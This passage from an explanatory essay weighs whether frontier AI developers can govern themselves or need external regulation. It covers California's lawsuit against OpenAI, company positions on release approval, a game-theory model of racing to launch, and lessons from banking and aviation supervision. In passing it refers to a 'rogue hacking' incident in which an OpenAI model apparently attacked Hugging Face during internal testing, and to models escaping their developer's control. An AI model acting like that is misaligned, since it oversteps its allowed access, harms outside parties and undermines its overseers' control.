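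OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had added, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. The comparison with other developers is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. It may help OpenAI against the nuisance claim if its testing was no worse than normal for the industry, but it is a poor answer to the claim about misleading statements, which depends on whether what OpenAI told people was true.

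The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Companies often resist broad subpoenas, and OpenAI may have good security reasons for withholding details of attacks. But if a state with legal power to demand records struggled to get a full list of incidents, part-time directors who rely on management's summaries may not have had one either. No public evidence shows whether the Safety and Security Committee knew of more than 80 incidents.

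California is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted only the 80 or so incidents, the two OpenAI entities would owe about $400,000 between them. If it counted a million misled customers as separate violations, they would owe $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Any money the Foundation paid would come from a charity, which is an odd way to protect the public. But naming the Foundation as a defendant puts pressure on the directors who are supposed to restrain the business.

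The court order that California seeks may matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Managers can relax an internal rule to meet a launch date, but they would risk contempt of court if they relaxed these measures. A trial could also make the committee's records public. By early December, no court had ruled on any of the claims.

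### Who can stop a release?

If managers at an American developer want to release a dangerous model and the board agrees or doesn't object, they don't need approval from any US authority. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary process for the government to review advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The government finished the review framework by its August deadline but didn't tell the public what was in it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies left out of the briefings might have to decide whether to take part in a process they couldn't read about.

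The European Commission could act once the model was on the European market. That would protect Europeans if the developer ran the model on its own computers and could switch it off, but would do much less if the developer had published the model's weights.

A state attorney general could ask a judge for an emergency order to block a model's release. The judge would want evidence that the release probably broke a law and that waiting for a trial would cause serious harm. The company would hold most of that evidence, and the state might have only days to find it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new model only when it releases the model, so the state's best chance of a warning would be an employee who came forward.

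The outside rules are therefore most useful to a board that is already willing to block a release. They provide directors with staff warnings, auditors' findings and a credible threat of legal trouble, which directors can use to resist managers who want to launch. If the directors don't want to stop the model, outsiders have very little power under the rules to stop it in time. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee is still the only body with a standing right to halt a release before it happens, and the attorneys general who secured that right can't use it themselves.

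## Can self-governance take the place of external regulation?

Self-governance can replace regulation when a company would lose enough from its own carelessness to be careful. It works badly when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, or when a careful company would lose its customers to a less careful competitor. Much of the debate about frontier AI is about how well these conditions describe the industry and whether governments would do any better.

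### The case for self-governance

President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by AI companies and sees the industry as critical to global competition, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Tam writes in *United States*, a guide for businesses, that Trump's administration has largely favoured voluntary, industry-led safeguards.

Among the heads of the big developers, Zuckerberg is the most openly opposed to outside control over releases. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the published positions of five companies and found that Meta rejects government review before release. Meta argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. It would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

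The best argument for self-governance is that developers know more about their models than regulators do, because their staff build the models, run the tests and see the failures first. A regulator who wanted to write a rule on monitoring models' reasoning would have to ask the developer's staff what the monitoring can catch, and the answer might change before the rule took effect.

Companies can also act faster than legislatures. OpenAI changed its instructions to on-call staff within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, while Congress had passed none of the main AI safety proposals by early December. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," the Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia said at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He was objecting to a federal bill that would stop states from making some rules of their own for three years,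 but his point applies to any law that takes that long to amend. Companies don't always act as quickly as they can, however, and OpenAI's staff had noticed the first signs of trouble in May.

A careless company may also lose customers, insurance and investors. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear operators finding that thorough records of good governance can reduce a company's liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. The paper adds that voluntary standards already carry some legal force. In 1932, an American court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio fell short of reasonable care, although this was common practice, because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer that skipped a cheap precaution could lose in court for the same reason, even if all its rivals had skipped it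 too. Self-governance is therefore less voluntary than it looks, but the pressure comes from courts, so this is partly an argument for outside law.

The law professor Stavros Gadinis argues in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) that corporate governance already regulates AI. He points out that Musk took his dispute with Altman to court under corporate law rather than to Congress. That case is a weak example because it was decided on timing and did not resolve any safety questions.

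Opponents of regulation also say that it protects large companies from small ones. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said at the debate Keith covered that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states. But he was asking for a single national standard, which is still regulation. Legislators can also exempt small developers from some rules, as California did with its strictest duties.

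### What the companies themselves ask for

Most of the large developers now say they want binding rules of some kind, but they disagree about whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop a release. The table summarises what Pielemeier and colleagues found.

| Company | Who could hold back a model | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency with power to test models and block releases | Random assignment of assessors to companies |
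| OpenAI | Position not stated, though it wants the government's existing testing centre to grow | Independent audits under every state's law |
| Google | Nobody at their own discretion; developers would certify themselves to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023 proposal) | A new regulator that licenses models | Testing as part of licensing |
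| Meta | Nobody before release | None mentioned |

A company may ask for a rule because it expects to benefit from it or because it expects it never to pass. The details of a company's proposals are therefore more informative than its general support for regulation, and Anthropic has published the most detail. It has also sent members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. The bill would apply only to the largest developers and would require regular reviews by outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to notify the Department of Commerce of an imminent danger.

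The bill would give the government a narrow power to block a model. Only the Department of Commerce could use it, and the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government would still have more power over releases than it does now, but officials would depend on the developer for most of their evidence.

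### Pressure to make money

The best-known case against self-governance comes from two former OpenAI board members. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They reasoned that OpenAI was the best candidate for self-governance because it began as a nonprofit and gave its board the job of protecting the mission. If self-governance failed there, they saw little reason to expect it to succeed elsewhere.

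Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist four days later. They rejected Toner and McCauley's account of events at OpenAI and cited WilmerHale's finding that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. They also wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" (quoted in Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). But they agreed that AI requires effective regulation, so their disagreement with Toner and McCauley was more about OpenAI's past than about whether companies should govern themselves.

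The new directors' good experience of Altman doesn't show much about how he treated the previous board. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that he was bound to seem open with new directors at first. He had just been reinstated after being dismissed for lack of candour, so he had a strong reason to be open.

Toner and McCauley's argument also has a gap. OpenAI's directors resisted commercial pressure when they dismissed Altman, risking the value of the whole company. They lost because they had almost no allies and had explained themselves badly, so a better-prepared board might have won. Still, the two former directors claimed only that self-governance is unreliable, and one clear failure in favourable conditions is decent evidence for that. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee has since requested are weak evidence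 that directors can sometimes resist commercial pressure.

### Gradual loss of the mission

Pressure for profit can also change a company slowly, without a crisis. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift". In their model, a bidder offers to buy a listed company and make it more profitable by doing something harmful. Each shareholder has so few votes that selling feels harmless, and even those who dislike the plan accept the money. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the harmful strategy before a bidder does.

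OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by weakening shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that they may have solved the wrong problem. It considers "superstakeholders" more dangerous than shareholders. These employees and suppliers own a share of future profits and provide work or computing power the company can't do without. An ordinary investor who dislikes a safety decision can complain or sell, but OpenAI's researchers and Microsoft could have brought the company to a halt.

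In February 2024, OpenAI let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An employee's existing shares would have nearly tripled in value over that time.

The chapter describes its account of November 2023 as partly speculative, and there is little evidence about employees' motives. People who own shares in AI companies also don't all press for the same decisions. Employees at OpenAI warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach, although a delay could have cost them money. The theory explains why staff may support a fast-growing company against its directors, but it doesn't predict how often they will.

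Companies could try to change these incentives. They could pay staff more shares if the company meets safety goals, but someone would have to decide whether it had met them, and a board that had itself drifted from the mission could set easy goals. Such shares also usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. Companies could also borrow on terms that protect the mission, for example with bonds that turn into shares if the founders abandon it. That would make drift expensive for existing shareholders, but few lenders would accept such terms, and AI companies need enormous amounts of capital.

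Anthropic has since partly addressed the problem of employees' financial interests by tying their votes mostly to the shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes will therefore have given up much of their personal gain, but they could still threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

### People with no vote

Even directors who are honest, well informed and faithful to their company's owners may accept too much risk, because many of the people who would suffer are neither owners nor customers. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested its models.

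Liability law narrows this gap by making companies pay for the harm they do, but a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners would lose at most $1 trillion. A board that thought only about the owners' money would count only a fifth of the damage. The nuclear industry has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues explain that US law caps operators' liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry, which speeds up compensation but doesn't limit the damage. The United States also regulates nuclear plants directly, through a federal commission that licenses and inspects them.

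Critics also question what right these directors have to decide. IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, written soon after Altman's dismissal, expressed alarm that the public was at the mercy of four directors who had barely explained themselves. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School warn that unelected directors at OpenAI and Anthropic can override shareholders in pursuit of a social mission, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026).

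Both complaints are fair, but one response is to seek better directors rather than more regulation. The IAI article expresses doubt about the "sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation" and hope for a form of corporate governance that represents humanity better. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, although they were not choosing between specific rules. Legislators eventually have to take notice of such opinions because they face voters, but a company's directors can ignore them. Even if one company's board did represent the public, the company would still have to compete with others whose boards did not.

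### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model that needs six more months of safety work. Each can wait or rush. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

The two companies are competing for a market worth 10. If they launch at the same time, they get 5 each. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. The expected damage from a rushed launch (the size of the possible damage multiplied by its probability) is 2 for the company that rushes, through lawsuits and lost customers; 1 for its rival, because the public blames the whole industry; and 6 for outsiders.

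| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5, outsiders lose 0 | A gets 1, B gets 6, outsiders lose 6 |
| A rushes | A gets 6, B gets 1, outsiders lose 6 | A gets 2, B gets 2, outsiders lose 12 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by rushing. It gets 6 instead of 5 if B waits, and 2 instead of 1 if B rushes. B faces the same choice, so both rush and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 5 each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither board is greedy or badly informed.

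Suppose A's directors wait anyway because they care about outsiders. A earns 1 instead of 2, and outsiders lose 6 instead of 12. So one careful board can reduce the harm to outsiders even if it loses ground to its rivals. But if a single rushed model is enough to do all the damage, for instance because both models could help the same criminals build the same weapon, A loses money by waiting and protects nobody. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause.

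A law can change the outcome. Suppose the government sets a fine of 2 for rushing and catches 60% of offenders. The expected fine is 1.2, more than the 1 a company gains by rushing. If B waits, A now gets 4.8 by rushing and 5 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 0.8 by rushing and 1 by waiting. Both companies wait, and both earn more than they did without the law. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law against rushing even if it would rush without one.

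The same law fails if the government catches only 40% of offenders, because the expected fine is then 0.8 and a company still gains by rushing. The fines in California's SB 53 would be far too small to deter rushing in a game like this one.

The law is also useless if companies would behave well without it. Suppose a rushed launch reduced the company's own payoff by 4 rather than 2. If B waited, A would get 4 by rushing and 5 by waiting. If B rushed, A would get 0 by rushing and 1 by waiting. Both companies would therefore wait even without a law. Defenders of self-governance believe that real companies face these incentives, and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits their view. But OpenAI made that decision soon after a public disaster, when another mistake would have been unusually damaging.

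A law that binds only A is a harder case, because A waits while B rushes, so A gets 1 and B gets 6. Outsiders are still better off than if both had rushed, unless one rushed model is enough to do all the harm. If B is a Chinese company, this is the outcome Zuckerberg fears. Christiano thinks reducing the danger to an acceptable level would take both domestic and international coordination. Anthropic has suggested a treaty with China, modelled on the Cold War agreements that limited nuclear weapons, to slow the use of AI to improve AI. An American law could still stop the American companies from racing each other, and how much they would lose by it depends on how far behind their foreign rivals are.

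A law can also cover the wrong activity. If it applied only to public releases, the two companies could delay their launches and race in private by using unfinished models for research. This possibility is realistic because the worst known incidents of 2026 happened during internal testing.

Companies might avoid the trap without any law, because they compete again with every new model. Suppose A and B agree to wait, and each will rush forever if the other breaks the agreement. If A cheats, it gains 1 now but loses 3 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 5. A therefore has no reason to cheat as long as it values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before.

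The best theoretical argument for voluntary agreements such as the White House Accord is that companies will keep to them if they expect rivals to retaliate against cheating. This works only if each company can tell whether the others have cheated, which is difficult when the cheating happens inside a laboratory. It also fails if a company thinks the current stage of competition will be decisive. Christiano believes that fully automated AI research could produce superintelligent systems within months. A chief executive who agreed, and who expected the first company to build such systems to stay ahead, would have little reason to worry about later retaliation.

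### Making safety committees compulsory

Some lawyers would leave decisions to companies but have the law dictate how companies make them. Fan and Nguyen (2025) studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* and concluded that the companies' unusual structures had created many problems. They propose that states amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI safety committee on its board.

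The committee would consist of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. Fan and Nguyen suggest that a venture capital association could publish a list of researchers willing to serve. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, hold management to it and require periodic audits. They base the idea on the audit committee that oversees a listed company's accounts. They concede that start-ups need nearly all their money to build models, but think AI safety is important enough to justify the cost.

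Expert members would fix a weakness of Anthropic's committee, where neither member is an AI specialist. If every developer had such a committee, a careful board would be less likely to face a rival that neglects safety. In the game above, directors who judged a release only on safety would wait regardless of what the other company did.

However, the committee Fan and Nguyen describe only makes recommendations, and a founder who controls the votes could still remove its members. Companies can also choose which state's corporate law governs them. If Delaware alone required the committee, a developer could reincorporate in Texas, as SpaceX did, but a federal law would be harder to avoid.

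Audit committees have a mixed record. Enron, the American energy company, had one made up of outside directors and chaired by a Stanford accounting professor. The company collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts, and a Senate investigation found that the directors had known about many of its risky practices and allowed them to continue. An AI safety committee would have a harder job, because it lacks agreed rules like those accountants have for measuring profit.

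### Supervision as in banking and aviation

Regulators of banks and aircraft makers have long overseen companies that know more than they do. These regulators rely on the companies' own controls but check whether those controls work.

A large American bank must have its own risk managers and internal auditors. Government examiners also read its confidential records, question its staff and tell it to fix weaknesses, ideally before anyone loses money. If the bank's board doesn't respond, regulators can restrict the bank's business, as the Federal Reserve did in 2018 when it barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance and controls. The Fed lifted the limit only in 2025. A supervisor with similar powers over OpenAI could have read the alert of June 2026 and asked the directors what they had done about it.

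In aviation, a new airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies its design. The manufacturer does most of the testing, and some of its employees make certification decisions on the agency's behalf. Kierans and colleagues note that makers of aircraft software must also keep records covering its whole life cycle so that officials can audit it. They argue that these requirements have helped innovation by making liability more predictable, which is plausible, though they don't measure the effect.

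Toner also wants AI companies to report incidents much as is done after plane crashes, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. This would help directors as well as regulators, because the board of one company could learn from an accident at another.

The 737 MAX shows how supervision of this kind can fail. Boeing made the plane's new flight-control software much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not know. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials about the software. The FAA had relied on Boeing for facts it could not easily check, much as OpenAI's directors had relied on Altman.

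Bank supervisors failed in a different way at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. They had already found many of the bank's problems but were too slow to act on them. The Federal Reserve itself counted 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks.

Regulators in both cases still had powers that no American authority has over AI models. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months after the second crash. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, which is a reason to require approval before release. But the FAA can use decades of crash data to decide which tests matter, while people who test AI models still disagree about what a good result means. A licence based on poor tests could lead directors to believe that an unsafe model is safe.

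### Could regulators do better?

Regulators would start out knowing less than the companies, and the gap may be growing. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Directors face this problem too, but a regulator can compare several companies' tests, employ full-time specialists and punish a company that lies to it. It won't have these advantages if it lacks money or can't hire people who understand the models.

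Regulators may also come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. Toner and McCauley warned of this themselves, urging policymakers to act independently of the leading companies and to watch for "regulatory 'moats'" that protect early entrants from competition, as quoted in Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024). A month before their essay, the US Department of Homeland Security had appointed Altman and the heads of Nvidia and Alphabet to a new 22-member board to advise it on AI safety.

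In an article on companies' use of AI, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, defends "the enduring importance of external regulation" and warns against letting corporations undermine it. The industry can do this by lobbying for weak laws or by influencing the officials who enforce them.

Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear plants followed formal compliance procedures but still had serious safety problems. Kierans and colleagues cite a study which found that the industry's system of governance encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". An AI company could likewise follow every paperwork rule while its tests remained unsafe.

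Politicians can also weaken a board directly. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, during a national security scandal, as the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he returned 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the directors. Nvidia makes chips rather than frontier models, but the episode resembles Altman's return, except that this time the government helped to reverse the board's decision. Senator Elizabeth Warren told AP that the scandal showed why Congress must regulate the industry.

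A regulator should be designed carefully to reduce the risk of capture, but that risk is a poor reason to rely on self-governance, because companies have even more influence over their own boards. One fairly simple safeguard is Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random, which would stop a developer from choosing a lenient one. Google's industry-funded body would need more protection from capture, since the companies it oversees would pay for it.

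A captured regulator does the most damage when its approval replaces every other check, including state laws. If Congress passed a weak federal law that overrode stronger state ones, the public could end up less protected than before. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued at the debate Keith covered that Congress should instead match the strongest protections the states have found. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but lawmakers still disagree about whether a federal law should override the states, and Trump could veto whatever they pass.
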